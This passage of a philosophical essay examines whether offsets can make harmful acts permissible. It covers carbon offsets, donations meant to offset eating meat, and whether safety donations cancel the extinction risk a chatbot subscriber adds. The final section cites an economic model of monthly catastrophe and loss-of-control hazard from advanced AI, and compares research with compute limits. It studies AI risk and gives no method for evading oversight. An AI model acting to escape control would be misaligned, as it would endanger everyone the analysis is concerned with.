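Best is always better than Offset, so maximising consequentialists seem to forbid offsetting. Askell replies that they also forbid Good, and so must condemn many vegetarians too. A vegetarian who spends the $50 on new sneakers also falls short of the best, and by these figures does less for others than someone who eats the steak and donates.

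Askell also doubts that Best is the right comparison, because an offset is something the diner would not have done without eating the steak. Actualists and possibilists disagree about such cases. Actualists compare what would happen after each choice, while possibilists compare what the person could do. Suppose you have papers to grade tonight, and you know that if you go to the movies you will come home and fall asleep. A possibilist says you should go, since you could still grade the papers afterward. An actualist says you should stay home, because otherwise the papers won't get done. Askell finds the actualist more convincing.

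Foerster applies the distinction to Jeff, who eats meat and donates $200. An actualist maximiser would say that Jeff may eat meat if his donation does at least as much good as the meat does harm, and if he would keep the $200 if he became a vegetarian. A possibilist would say that he acts wrongly, because he could give up meat and donate anyway.

Some philosophers reject actualism because of results like this one. If Marvin the arsonist would give nothing to fire safety without burning down a house first, and his gift saves at least as many people as he kills, an actualist maximiser seems committed to permitting the fire, so that his unwillingness to help excuses the killing. The movie example doesn't support such excuses, because the prediction that you will fall asleep is a reason to stay at home and do your duty, whereas Jeff uses a prediction about himself to get out of a duty. Jeff also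 remains able to donate no matter what he eats for dinner, while falling asleep would make you unable to grade papers.

Satisficing consequentialists, who require only that people do enough good, don't offer much help. Foerster distinguishes a global version, which looks at everything a person does in their life, from a local version, which looks at each action alone. On the local version, Jeff's donation doesn't affect whether his dinner does enough good. On the global version, a year of meat might take him below the required amount and the donation might bring him back above it. But then someone who is already far above it needs no offset, and a doctor who has saved hundreds of lives could presumably commit a murder without doing wrong.

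Rule consequentialists ask which rules would do the most good. If everyone followed the rules perfectly, a rule to refrain and give would probably do more good than one that allowed offsetting. If people accepted the rules but often fell short, an easier rule might do more good because more of them would keep to it. Foerster thinks this leaves some room for offsetting, though he points out that ordinary morality is also fairly easy to follow and arguably doesn't allow offsetting.

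Non-consequentialists can object to Offset without appealing to Best. Many of them think giving is optional but not harming others is required, so they object simply because the diner could have skipped the steak. The strength of this objection depends partly on how much the diner would give up by skipping it. Saving the second child in Horton's case requires no further sacrifice, while choosing Best over Offset requires a small one, giving up a steak.

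People who know they won't do everything they should have another option, which Foerster calls moral triaging. They list their duties and start with those that achieve the most morally for the effort. If donating $200 matters as much as being vegetarian and is much easier, Jeff should donate first, and he may run out of willpower before he gives up meat. He would then behave exactly as he did when he was offsetting, but he would no longer claim that the donation makes eating meat permissible. This seems to keep the sensible part of the thought that he wouldn't have done both.

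### Baras on avoiding emissions

Baras prefers avoiding emissions to offsetting them, mainly because real offsets rarely cancel emissions completely. Carbon in fossil fuels would otherwise have stayed out of the air for 100 to 200 million years on average, while trees rot and return most of their carbon within a hundred years or so. Paying to protect one forest may just send the loggers to another. The usual calculations also leave out the emissions passengers cause by adding to the demand for aircraft and airports and by encouraging other people to fly. As an ethics professor, Baras especially worries about encouraging others. Slow offsets also allow faster warming, which leaves people and ecosystems less time to adapt. When he was writing, Lufthansa charged €770 to offset a tonne immediately and €20 to offset it ten years later.

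In principle, a traveller could deal with all of this, and with the risk that an offset will fail, by buying more offsets. Baras cites the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argues that it is unfair to impose risks on people who may reasonably be more cautious than you are. If she is right, an offset that is only expected to cancel out the harm is not enough, but a larger one might be.

Buying more offsets doesn't answer Baras's objection about personal involvement. Imagine that many people are secretly adding toxin to a reservoir, and others will suffer terribly from drinking the water. You could add some toxin and take the same amount out, or add none. He thinks adding none is significantly better, even if the choices are otherwise morally equal, because adding toxin involves you in a harmful scheme.

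Garrett Cullity objected that greenhouse gas harms people much less directly than a toxin, and that small emissions may prevent almost as much harm as they cause. Baras replied with an example in which people throw carrots into a reservoir instead of toxin. Carrots are harmless in themselves, but this reservoir contains a chemical that reacts with them, so that two carrots in three make the water more toxic and one makes it less toxic. He thinks throwing in a carrot and taking out a different one is no better than doing the same with toxin.

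It is hard to tell from these examples how much personal involvement matters. They hold everything else equal, so they suggest that involvement matters as a tie-breaker, but a traveller may have good reasons to fly. Baras would prefer emitting and offsetting if it lowered total emissions significantly. To show that involvement still counts when the difference is small, he imagines buying a private jet that somebody else would otherwise buy. But he stipulates that the other buyer would emit slightly less, so the climate effect is already a reason not to buy the jet.

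He also believes that people are obliged to make large cuts without relying on offsets, and that academics, for instance, should fly to fewer conferences. This conclusion depends mostly on the practical failings of offsets, which he considers more serious than the problem of involvement.

### Malaria or carbon?

An average American emits about 1,200 tonnes of greenhouse gas in a lifetime. Stefánsson estimates that offsetting all of it through the most cost-effective charity would cost about $6,000 and add between six months and seven years to other people's lives in total. The Malaria Consortium saves a life for $3,000 to $5,000, so the same $6,000 would save one or two people. Most people saved this way are young children, who would each gain more than 57 years of life.

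Even if we take the highest estimate for offsetting and the lowest for malaria, the malaria charity adds about ten times as many years of life. At the $15 a tonne that most serious sellers charged, the gap is three times as wide. The charity still adds more at $1.34 a tonne, the most optimistic price Stefánsson mentions. Offsetting a lifetime's emissions would then cost about $1,600, which would buy roughly 18 years of life at the malaria charity. Neither comparison counts benefits to animals or the effect of malaria on children's intelligence, but Stefánsson doubts that these would reverse the result.

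Broome grants that other charities do more good. But he says people who emit and give the money to one of those charities still act unjustly, and morality doesn't normally permit injustice for the sake of a greater good. His exception for thoroughgoing altruists doesn't cover these donors, because giving a few hundred dollars cancels out only a small part of what most emitters gain from emitting.

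Stefánsson answers that this works only if offsetting prevents the injustice. He denies that it does, because the offset probably protects different people than the emissions harm. In that case, the choice is between two ways of helping strangers, and malaria treatment helps them more. But if Barry and Cullity are right that a well-timed offset can leave nobody's prospects worse, Broome can say that the offset, unlike the malaria donation, avoids an injustice.

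Stefánsson thinks giving to the malaria charity would probably still be better. The expected harm to any one person is tiny, so the reason to remove it is weak and the chance to save a child outweighs it. This is awkward for him, because he also assumes these tiny expected harms are significant enough to make a Sunday drive unjust. He could say that a reason may be strong enough to rule out a pleasure drive but too weak to outweigh saving a child's life. That is plausible, but he would have to give up Broome's view that justice normally takes priority.

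Another argument for offsetting is that you should fix what you break. Stefánsson replies that if you break Abel's window, you owe it to Abel to fix it, and mending Beatrice's bike instead won't do. The atmosphere isn't a person, so you can't owe it a repair. Your emissions may have damaged somebody's home or body, but an offset doesn't repair that damage. Baras is inclined to think that emitters have a stronger duty to reduce greenhouse gas than to solve problems they had no part in creating, but he admits he can't yet state the idea precisely.

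### Is the duty to minimise injustice?

Broome's reply also assumes that justice requires offsetting in particular. Lawford-Smith questions this by listing other injustices that ordinary shoppers contribute to. Phones may contain minerals that fund a war in the Democratic Republic of Congo, clothes may come from sweatshops, and buying oil may keep a dictator in power. Someone could perhaps avoid all this by moving to the country and growing their own vegetables, but she thinks morality can't demand that much, so she reduces the duty to one of minimising injustice.

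If some injustices are clearly worse than others, people should address the worst first. But it may be impossible to rank harm to workers against harm to animals, or harm to people now against harm to people in the future. In that case, Lawford-Smith thinks people may choose according to their sympathies, and someone who does enough about sweatshops doesn't need to offset their flights.

Tank concludes the opposite, that almost everyone has to offset, because he considers only the harm from emissions, while Lawford-Smith weighs that harm against everything else a person contributes to.

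Her argument supports the malaria charity less than it might seem. Curing malaria does a lot of good, but it doesn't make the donor's phone or flight any less unjust. If the aim is to minimise one's own injustice, the relevant alternative to a carbon offset is a phone made without conflict minerals. She leaves open that a very large gain in goodness could justify a small loss in justice, and saving a child's life might be such a gain.

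Offsetting also seems too cheap to displace much else, at about 20 cents a day by Stefánsson's figures. To show that the money should go elsewhere, Lawford-Smith would need an example of something that reduces injustice more for the same amount.

### Victims who are already better off than they should be

In *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, Berkey agrees with Stefánsson and further argues that doing more good can take priority even when an offset would protect the people the donor put at risk. In his example, Jennifer likes to go for aimless drives in a car that emits a mildly carcinogenic gas, which stays within a quarter of a mile. She drives through a wealthy neighbourhood because few people live there. Five drives in a year raise each resident's risk of cancer by about 0.01 percent. For $1,000, she could remove as much gas from the neighbourhood as she added.

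Berkey thinks Jennifer wronged the residents but should spend the $1,000 elsewhere. They are richer and live longer than they would in a just society, which he thinks weakens their claim on her money. She could remove the same amount of gas from a poor neighbourhood, where cancer rates might be 25 times as high, or give to a malaria charity. He doubts that the wealthy residents could reasonably complain, although she may owe them an apology.

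This is easier to accept because the donation does much more good than her drives do harm. If a hundred people live near her route, her drives cause about 0.01 expected cases of cancer, while $1,000 for malaria saves between a fifth and a third of a life. But the example doesn't transfer easily to carbon, because most of the people harmed by emissions are poor, so their claims are not weaker in the way Berkey describes. For carbon, the case for giving elsewhere therefore has to depend on how much more good the money would do.

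Berkey also doesn't say that a malaria donation would make Jennifer's drives permissible. He and Stefánsson both take the emissions as given and ask how to spend the money. A reader could accept everything they say and still conclude that Jennifer should have stayed at home.

### What counts as the same cause?

Some people in the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good, object to offsetting as a habit. Suppose you buy milk from a cow that a farmer treated badly. You could help that cow, or give to a charity for cows, to one for farm animals in general, or to whichever charity does the most good. People who offset tend to choose something like farm animals, which the critics find arbitrary. They accept that carbon is different, because one molecule of carbon dioxide has the same effect as any other.

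Askell argues that if offsetting is acceptable because it leaves the world better off, it doesn't matter whether those helped resemble those harmed. If $30 for a charity that helps people does as much good as $50 for one that helps animals, the steak eater may give the $30. Chappell agrees in *Three kinds of offsetting* that there is no clear moral reason to offset within the same cause. He thinks it is enough to do more good than harm over a lifetime, which most law-abiding people probably manage through their work and social lives before they give anything to charity. But if so, most people can fly and eat steak without paying anything extra. That hardly counts as offsetting, since the good they do at work would have happened anyway.

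Someone who offsets to avoid wronging anyone has a reason for their choice of cause, since the donation has to protect those they put at risk. So does a consequentialist, who will pick the most effective charity. The choice is hardest to defend for someone like Jeff, who gives to a similar cause that helps different victims. His donation doesn't protect the animals he harms, and it may not do the most good either.

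The critics also worry that offsetting skews people's priorities. Much of the world's suffering comes from disease and other natural causes, and donors who concentrate on harms they caused may overlook it. If they encourage others to offset, those people may also learn to give according to what they have done wrong, rather than what they can afford or what others need.

Defenders reply that the money for offsets need not come out of what people give to effective charities. Someone who gives away a tenth of their income can spend the rest as they like, and nobody objects when they spend $5 of it on ice cream, so it would be strange to object when they spend it on helping animals instead. Working out the price of an offset can also stop people from worrying about trivial harms. If the harm from a hot shower would cost a hundredth of a cent to offset, there is no point in taking cold showers.

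The critics doubt that people can divide their money so neatly, since other people's needs are still a reason to give away more than a tenth. Some donors answer that they need a fixed budget, because weighing every purchase against a stranger's needs makes them miserable. Whichever side is right, the effect of spending $5 to offset a steak depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Offsetting leaves less for people with malaria if the donor would have given the $5 to a malaria charity, but not if they would have spent it on ice cream.

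## Can a donation to animal charities make eating meat permissible?

Offsetting a steak is harder to defend than offsetting a flight, because a donation to an animal charity usually helps different animals from those the diner harms. A few proposals more closely resemble carbon offsetting because they cancel the demand that the diner adds.

### How a purchase reaches an animal

A commenter on *Beyond 'Go Vegan'*, a forum post about offsetting a diet, pointed out that buying a steak does harm by adding to demand, which leads farmers to raise more animals. The purchase can't hurt the cow that the steak came from, because that cow is already dead.

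Buying a chicken increases production on average, even though most single purchases probably have no effect. The Prindle Institute's *Why It's OK To Buy that Steak* uses a similar point about single purchases to argue that buying a steak may be acceptable even if society as a whole ought to eat differently. But suppose a supermarket orders chickens in batches of 100. Selling one more chicken usually changes nothing, but about one time in a hundred it triggers another order. Shoppers can't tell which sale will do this, so each chicken they buy adds about one to production on average. The real average is probably lower, because extra demand raises the price slightly and other people buy less. Carbon emissions are similar, since a particular tonne may kill many people or nobody.

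*How we estimate the impact of donations and the cost to offset* (2024), by the donation platform FarmKind, describes the charities that the platform recommends to people who want to offset their diets. The Humane League presses companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Shrimp Welfare Project gives producers electrical stunners so that shrimp don't suffocate while conscious. Some of the charities reduce the number of animals on farms, but much of their work improves conditions for animals that farmers would have raised anyway. In such cases, the donation gives somewhat better housing to chickens other than the extra one that the diner causes to live in a crowded shed.

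### MacAskill's asymmetry

The philosopher William MacAskill accepts carbon offsets but rejects meat offsets. In a passage Deigan quotes from *Doing Good Better* (2015), he argues that with effective carbon offsets "you're preventing anyone being harmed by your emissions in the first place". He contrasts this with paying to make up for adultery, which leaves the betrayed partner just as betrayed. A donation to an animal welfare charity also seems not to prevent the original harm, because the extra chickens raised to meet the donor's demand still suffer.

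Carbon offsetting seems to work because all emissions go into the same atmosphere, so removing a tonne in one country makes up for adding a tonne in another. Farms aren't connected in this way, so treating pigs better in Brazil doesn't help a chicken in Ohio.

Carbon and meat offsetting are more alike if the critics of carbon offsetting are right about how emissions affect the weather. Nikita's trees would then protect different people from those her flight harms, just as Jeff's $200 helps different animals from those his meals harm. Anyone who accepts that argument has to reject MacAskill's conclusion about carbon offsetting, though they can still accept his conclusion about meat.

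Barry and Cullity defend carbon offsets on the ground that offsetting can leave nobody's prospects worse. This defence is hard to extend to meat, because the extra chickens would not have existed without the added demand and so had no earlier prospects for a donation to restore. This is a version of the non-identity problem, but it does little to excuse the diner. If life in a factory shed is worse than no life at all, causing a chicken to live it is bad for that chicken, and a better life for other chickens doesn't help it. If the chicken's life is worth living, the diner may not have harmed it by having it bred, and the objection to eating it would have to be about how farmers treat it or about killing it.

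### Cancelling the demand

Deigan suggests a form of meat offsetting that is closer to carbon offsetting. The main harms to farmed animals plausibly depend on how much demand particular suppliers face during particular periods. Someone who adds to that demand and also reduces it by the same amount would resemble the bystander who swaps one weight on the zapping machine for another. Paying somebody else not to buy meat might achieve this, but paying for roomier sheds would not, because the extra demand would remain.

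Deigan admits that offsetting by paying someone else not to buy meat would be difficult. You would need to know that the person was about to buy the meat, that your payment would stop them, and that they wouldn't buy something equally objectionable instead. The offset would also fail if they had planned the purchase because they expected you to pay them.

Two friends in a restaurant could perhaps meet these conditions if both were about to order chicken and one paid for the other to have lentils instead. But this looks very similar to Meg paying Ned to cancel his boat trip, and Barry and Cullity would still hold the friend who eats the chicken responsible for all the harm caused by that meal.

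In *Demand offsetting* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a scheme for eggs that doesn't require anyone to give them up:

1. Farmers raise hens in very good conditions and sell the eggs on the wholesale market as if they were ordinary eggs.
2. An inspector checks how the farmers treat the hens and how many eggs they have sold, then issues one certificate per egg.
3. The farmers sell the certificates online to cover the extra cost of treating the hens well.
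4. Someone who eats an ordinary egg buys a certificate to go with it.

Buying the egg alone would indirectly cause a factory farm to produce one more. The certificate pays for a humane egg to enter the same wholesale supply, where it replaces a factory-farmed one. A little algebra suggests that the two effects cancel even when prices change. Let F(p) be the number of eggs that factory farms supply at price p, and D(p) the number that everyone else buys. If offsetters eat e eggs and their certificates add h humane eggs, the price settles where

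F(p) + h = D(p) + e.

When h equals e, the two terms cancel, so the price and the number of factory-farmed eggs are the same as if the offsetters had eaten no eggs and bought no certificates. Buying two certificates for each egg would reduce factory farming.

The wholesale market therefore does for eggs roughly what the atmosphere does for carbon. A strict critic could still call this forestalling, because the humane egg stops another shopper's purchase from supporting a factory farm, much as an efficient stove reduces the emissions from a family's dinner. But the offsetter could instead have bought and eaten the humane egg, leaving the factory-farmed one for the other shopper. Either way, the farms produce the same eggs and the hens live the same lives, so it is hard to believe that permissibility depends on who eats which egg.

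The scheme works only if the farmers would not have kept those hens without the certificates, and if the hens' lives are good enough that nothing is left to offset. Manifold Markets' *Egg offsets* sketches how to start such a scheme. It names Vital Farms as a possible supplier but says negotiating with the company would probably be hard. Organisers could begin by buying good eggs at retail prices, though checking them would be a problem. They would also need someone to use these eggs in place of ordinary ones without taking credit for it.

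### What could Jeff's $200 achieve?

Most people who try to offset eating meat donate to charities, as Jeff does. Of the moral theories Foerster examines, only some kinds of consequentialism clearly or possibly imply that donating makes eating meat permissible.

Even if offsetting is possible, there may be limits on which good acts can offset which bad ones. Foerster lists several without endorsing any. The good act might have to concern the same subject as the bad one, so that Jeff could give to an animal charity but not to an anti-malaria one. Its consequences might have to be at least as good as those of avoiding the bad act, which is the test Jeff applies.

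A stricter test compares the moral reasons for the two acts. If doing harm is worse than allowing it, Jeff may have a stronger reason not to eat meat than to give $200, even though each would spare animals the same amount of suffering. In that case, $200 would be too little. Alternatively, the good act might have to go beyond duty. Jeff can't offset his dinner by not murdering anyone, because he already has a duty not to murder. If he also has a duty to give $200 to animal charities, that gift can't offset his dinner either.

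Foerster also asks whether a donation could cancel the blame for eating meat even if it can't make eating it permissible. He thinks it could, depending on Jeff's motives. He adopts the philosopher Julia Markovits's account of praise, which says that people deserve credit for a good act to the extent that they do it for the reasons that make it good. Jeff's donation is good because it helps animals, so if he gives only to keep his own moral record clean, he earns no credit to set against the blame.

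If the donor gives because he doesn't want to leave the world worse, he is presumably moved at least partly by concern for animals. Most people have mixed motives, and Foerster is unsure whether the partial credit for giving $200 would outweigh the blame for eating meat. He suggests that donating a kidney to a stranger is so good that even 5 percent of the usual praise probably would. No calculator can account for motives, since two people with the same diet and donation might deserve different amounts of credit.

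Moral triaging avoids these difficulties because it only ranks duties. It ranks them by the strength of the moral reason for each one divided by the effort or well-being it takes. Suppose the reason to do A is slightly stronger than the reason to do either B or C, but you are only willing to make enough effort to do A alone or both B and C. You should start with B and C, because together they matter more. Critics might object that this means planning to do wrong. Foerster replies that preparing for possible failure is different from intending to fail.

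This reply seems right, as long as Jeff keeps "stop eating meat" on his list. If he crosses it off because he has donated, he is offsetting again.

### What does $23 a month pay for?

FarmKind's Compassion Calculator estimates how much a person would need to donate to offset their diet. In August 2025, the reported figure for an average American, whose diet involves some 269 animals a year, was about $23 a month. That comes to about $276 a year, not far above Jeff's $200. Most of the 269 animals are presumably shrimp, since FarmKind's example diet has 33 chickens, 1.5 pigs and 8 fish.

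For land animals, FarmKind divides United Nations figures on how many kilograms of each product people consume by how much each animal yields. It averages figures for six rich English-speaking countries and adjusts for children and vegetarians. For fish and shrimp, it uses American figures and leaves out wild-caught animals. It then adds animals that die before slaughter, a share of about 1 percent for beef cows but over 25 percent for shrimp and many kinds of fish.

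Next comes the cost of helping. For each kind of animal, the sum is roughly

animals farmed × cost of helping one animal ÷ share of its suffering that the help prevents.

FarmKind's explanation says to divide the number of animals by the cost, but multiplying them gives an amount in dollars. By one estimate, chickens raised under the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of welfare standards for companies, suffer about half as much as other chickens. A donor therefore has to help two chickens to offset each one they eat. This is why, as FarmKind's *Make a difference for animals* explains, donors help far more animals than they eat, but help each one less. FarmKind then increases the result, sometimes doubling it, to allow for errors.

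A few choices have a large effect on the price:

| Assumption | FarmKind's choice | Effect of a different choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which animals the money must help | The same kinds as the donor eats | About $10 a year if one cheap charity could offset everything |
| Suffering prevented by better chicken standards | About 50% | The cost for chickens doubles if it is 25% |
| Extra costs of pig campaigns | Adds 50% for past work and 250% for enforcement | The cost for pigs falls by at least three-quarters without them |
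| What counts as harm | Suffering on farms | The cost rises if killing or wild-caught fish also count |

The $10 is a rough guess by a commenter on FarmKind's *Using a diet offset calculator to encourage effective giving for farmed animals*, who also noted that offsetting 8.3 farmed fish cost $117 a year, which would be over two-fifths of $276. FarmKind has donors offset fish through a fish charity, even though helping shrimp or chickens is much cheaper. Matching species makes the offset less arbitrary and avoids having to decide how many shrimp are worth one pig. But it doesn't help the particular fish that the donor's meals add to production.

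The evidence is uneven too. FarmKind considers its estimate for the Good Food Institute, which it uses to price beef and dairy, probably its weakest. That estimate relies on forecasts of how much meat people will eat if meat substitutes improve quickly or slowly, and on a guess about how much difference the institute makes. FarmKind also warns that its estimates of suffering are "directionally accurate at best", and it often uses data from the charities themselves. One commenter pointed out that charities have hidden costs, such as volunteers' time and failed campaigns. FarmKind answered that its safety margins should cover these.

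Whether the offset should cost $10 or $276 matters less to someone who thinks killing animals is wrong. Cage-free hens still go to slaughter, so getting hens out of cages might make up for suffering but not for a killing, no matter how many hens it helps.

### The dispute among animal advocates

FarmKind uses "offset" in its calculator only to compare amounts of harm and good. It doesn't claim that donating makes eating meat permissible, and it leaves open whether eating meat and donating is as acceptable as abstaining. It thinks the important comparison is between meat eaters who donate and meat eaters who don't, because few of its users would otherwise change their diets. If someone does donate instead of changing their diet, FarmKind expects the result for animals to be neutral or better.

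Vox's *You feel guilty about eating meat. Can a donation fix your dilemma?* (2025) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his listeners had given over $2 million through FarmKind, nearly 1 percent of what the worldwide movement against factory farming spends in a year. Patel only hinted at offsetting, so most of that money may have been given as ordinary charity rather than as offsets.

In January 2026 FarmKind ran a campaign called "Forget Veganuary", after the organisation that asks people to try a vegan diet each January. Three competitive eaters promoted donations to offset their meals. Donaldson (2025) reports in *Former Veganuary cheerleader quits to run meat-eating campaign* that the campaign's spokeswoman was Toni Vernelli, who had been Veganuary's head of communications for nearly six years. Veganuary responded in the forum thread *ClimateDoc's Shortform* that it had known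 a campaign was coming but had no part in its message and hadn't seen the website before the launch.

Salzani (2025), in *Forget Veganuary, Buy an Indulgence*, compared the donations to the medieval practice of paying for forgiveness. A commenter on FarmKind's later account of the campaign imagined a domestic abuse charity paying a violent man to tell other abusers to carry on and send money for bandages. This comparison will seem fair to anyone who thinks eating meat gravely wrongs a particular animal, and FarmKind's figures don't rebut it. It is less persuasive to someone who thinks the diner makes a small contribution to a large harm.

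Others accused FarmKind of insincerity, since both its founders are vegan and they had set out to "bait" newspapers that dislike veganism. Defenders replied that prominent advocates had since the 1990s doubted the value of changing diets. FarmKind acknowledged that it should have consulted more widely and shown Veganuary the website beforehand. It still thinks the campaign probably didn't put many people off veganism, but it didn't measure this. The campaign's effect on public attitudes is a separate question from whether a donor's own meals are permissible.

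FarmKind attributed between $16,692 and $59,262 in donations to the campaign by 22 January, or between $0.82 and $3.27 for each dollar it spent. Even the lower figure may be too high because, as a commenter pointed out, FarmKind didn't subtract what new donors would have given in an ordinary January. Across the platform as a whole, some donors would have given to the same charities anyway. FarmKind says it raised about $13 for every dollar it spent in 2025, but estimates that it increased giving by only about $3 per dollar.

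FarmKind also argues that donating can do things that changing one's diet can't. People can cut out only the meat they now eat, but they can give much more than it costs to offset their diet. They can also give to make up for meat they ate in the past, as Tank thinks people must do for past emissions. FarmKind accepts that this can't help the animals already eaten. These are good reasons to donate, but a vegan can act on them too.

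One donor commented that he had started using the calculator after Patel's podcast and expected to give about $54,000 over his lifetime, more than three times what $23 a month adds up to in sixty years. He put his chance of becoming a lifelong vegan below 5 percent, so nearly all of his giving is probably a gain for animals. An actualist could count that prediction in his favour, while a possibilist would say that he could both give the $54,000 and stop eating meat.

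## Would a safety donation cancel the risk that the donor adds?

A safety donation resembles a carbon offset in some ways and Jeff's gift to animal charities in others. Broome, Barry and Cullity, Berkey and Deigan developed their tests with other harms in mind, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation, and they might reject parts of it. If we assume for now that AI acceleration is dangerous, the tests give roughly these results:

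| Test | Carbon | Meat | Extinction risk from AI | Job loss and fraud from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the offset protect those put at risk? | It can restore everyone's prospects, but may change who gets hurt | Usually not | Yes, if it works in time | Usually not |
| Do the act and the offset change the same quantity? | Yes, greenhouse gas in the air | Only if the offset cancels demand | Perhaps, if safety knowledge counts | No |
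| What if the offset comes late? | A little more harm in the meantime | The extra animals still suffer | It may be useless | Some people have already lost out |
| Can the donor measure what they add? | Roughly | Roughly | No | No |

### The same eight billion people

Suppose Mina pays for a chatbot for a year, and this raises the chance that AI will kill everyone by one in ten trillion. The number is invented, but with eight billion people alive it comes to 0.0008 expected deaths, close to the 0.0009 that John and colleagues give for Nikita's flight. Mina then donates to a safety group, and this lowers the chance of extinction by the same amount. Nobody is now more likely to die in an AI catastrophe than if she had done neither.

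Stefánsson objects to carbon offsets because they probably benefit different people from those the emissions harm. This objection is much weaker when the harm is extinction. The risk is like a roulette wheel with ten trillion pockets, some of which mean death for everyone. Mina's subscription makes one safe pocket deadly, and her donation makes one deadly pocket safe. Wherever the ball lands, the same eight billion people live or die together, so she has changed the circumstances in which they would die without moving the harm from one group to another.

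Someone who judges acts by how they turn out can still object. If the ball lands in the pocket that Mina made deadly, her subscription has killed everyone and her donation hasn't helped anyone. Her defence therefore depends on Barry and Cullity's reply that we should judge risky acts by the prospects they give people beforehand. John and colleagues would presumably compare her to Carolina, whose vest restored everyone's prospects but did not make it permissible to shoot.

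To restore everyone's prospects, Mina's donation also has to lower the risk in roughly the same years in which her subscription raises it. Acceleration might, for example, bring a catastrophe forward from 2050 to 2035. A woman who is 85 today would probably die of other causes before 2050, so she is exposed only to a catastrophe in 2035. If the donation lowers the risk only in 2050, it does not help this woman.

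Other harms from AI fall on particular people. Rosa, a translator, may lose her job a year sooner because AI improved faster, and somebody else may lose their savings to a caller with a cloned voice. Research into keeping powerful AI under control won't replace the year's wages Rosa loses. For these harms, Mina is much more like Jeff, who helps some chickens and eats others. Misuse is sometimes different, because an engineered pandemic would threaten nearly everyone. A donor could lower that risk by paying for pandemic defences.

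Mina has a reply that Jeff lacks. Rosa is one of the eight billion, so a donation that more than cancels the extinction risk also gives her a slightly better chance of staying alive. If the improvement is large enough, her prospects as a whole may be no worse, even counting the effect on her wages. Whether that is enough depends on whether a benefit of one kind can make up for a different kind of harm to the same person. Deigan's rule treats each aspect of a harm separately, so he would probably say that Mina needs Rosa's consent. Barry and Cullity might be more lenient, since they assess people's prospects.

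### Is there anything like a tonne?

Broome's arithmetic works because a flight and an offset both change the amount of greenhouse gas in the air. AI risk has no obvious equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, but a recent economic model suggests a candidate. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the period between AI that automates software engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. In each month of this period there is some chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control:

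monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed of progress] × e^(−S)

F is how capable the best AI is, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F), called state hazard, is the danger of having a system of that capability in use for a month. The term with k(F), called step hazard, is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both hazards.

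A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), points out that slowing down does not by itself reduce either kind of danger, because the world still has to take every step and spends more months with each system. A delay helps because people can use the time to learn how to make AI safe. If this is right, acceleration does harm by leaving people with less safety knowledge when each new system arrives. A research donation pays for that same knowledge, which is therefore the closest equivalent to the tonne in carbon offsetting.

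Some arithmetic with Gan's numbers shows how an offset would work. In the main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of about 1.39. Finishing a month earlier adds 0.083 to that total. Extra safety knowledge of 0.06, available from the start, would lower the total by the same amount (0.06 × 1.39 ≈ 0.083). Safety research at the model's usual pace would produce that much knowledge in about three weeks.

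The three weeks would stay the same if AI were much less dangerous. Halving h and k at every level of capability would halve both the harm from losing a month and the benefit of extra safety knowledge. So a donor wouldn't need to know how dangerous AI is, just as Broome's emitter doesn't need to know how much harm a tonne does.

To cancel the risk they add, the donor would need to know how much acceleration they cause and how much safety knowledge their money buys. Elson could look up his flight's emissions, 2.09 tonnes, but Mina has no such figure to consult. According to Gan, nobody has measured how productive safety research is in units of hazard. The figures in both papers describe a scenario taken largely from the AI Futures Project's judgments and are not estimates of the real risk.

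Research also can't replace everything that time provides. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that people and institutions may not respond any faster when AI progress speeds up. If legislators need three years to agree on a law, a research grant doesn't make up for a month they lost to acceleration.

The donation may also improve the safety of a different AI system from the one the donor pays for. Suppose Mina subscribes to one company's chatbot and funds a safety method that only a rival company uses. If the first company's system then kills everyone, she looks like Deigan's bystander who stops someone else's zap and gives the victim an identical one. The same people suffer the same harm, but from a source she contributed to. Funding research that every company uses would mostly avoid this problem.

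### When the research comes too late

A year's delay makes little difference to a carbon offset, but the danger from AI may be concentrated in a few months. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the hazard falls in the last three of the 18 months. A method that becomes usable after 15 months can still reduce that part of the hazard, so a donor could make up for the delay by buying a third more. One that becomes usable after 18 months does nothing, because Gan assumes that by then the danger has passed or the catastrophe has happened.

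Nor can anyone compensate the victims of extinction afterwards, as Hiroki compensated Gemma, because nobody will be left to pay.

A donor might wait because safety research may become more productive as AI improves, and because work on today's systems may not apply to later ones. Gan weighs these advantages against the danger of leaving people unprotected in the meantime. A donor who waits risks other people's lives as well as their own.

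The donor's contribution to AI also takes time to have an effect. Mina's $20 may help pay for computer chips that a company installs next year and uses to train a system the year after. If she gives to researchers today, their work might be ready before that system is. Giving before she subscribes would make that more likely.

### Removing danger or stopping other people

Barry and Cullity give people credit for removing a risk but not for getting someone else to refrain from imposing one. Safety donations are hard to sort into these two categories.

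Technical research is the closest to removal, because it can make AI systems that already exist, or that somebody will build anyway, less dangerous. It doesn't take any AI out of the world, though, since nobody can remove a discovery the way Meg removes toxin from the river. The donor isn't taking another person's place, so research seems to pass the test that Meg fails when she pays Ned to stay at home. Research also resembles adaptation to climate change, which Cripps compared to soundproofing a neighbour's walls.

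Campaigns to slow other companies are a form of forestalling. An employee of one AI company who pays for a campaign against its rival is acting much as Meg does with Ned. Chappell might defend the employee by blaming the rival, but the employee's own company is imposing the same sort of risk.

A law that requires safety tests may forestall harm by restraining a rival, and it may also make the donor's own company or chatbot safer. Even strict critics should count the second effect, because it is like fitting a filter to your own smokestack. Half of the money in *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions* went to GovAI, which works on regulation, so Ladish's offset probably relied on both effects.

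The donations that pass the strict test most easily may not do the most good. In Gan's main scenario, requiring every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 percent. Putting the same limit on the share each company uses to make AI more capable lowers it to 4.1 percent, because development then takes 69 months instead of 18. Restraint by one company achieves much less because its rivals slow down only partly. If the real world resembles this scenario, a campaign for a limit on every company could do far more good than research, provided it has a reasonable chance of success.

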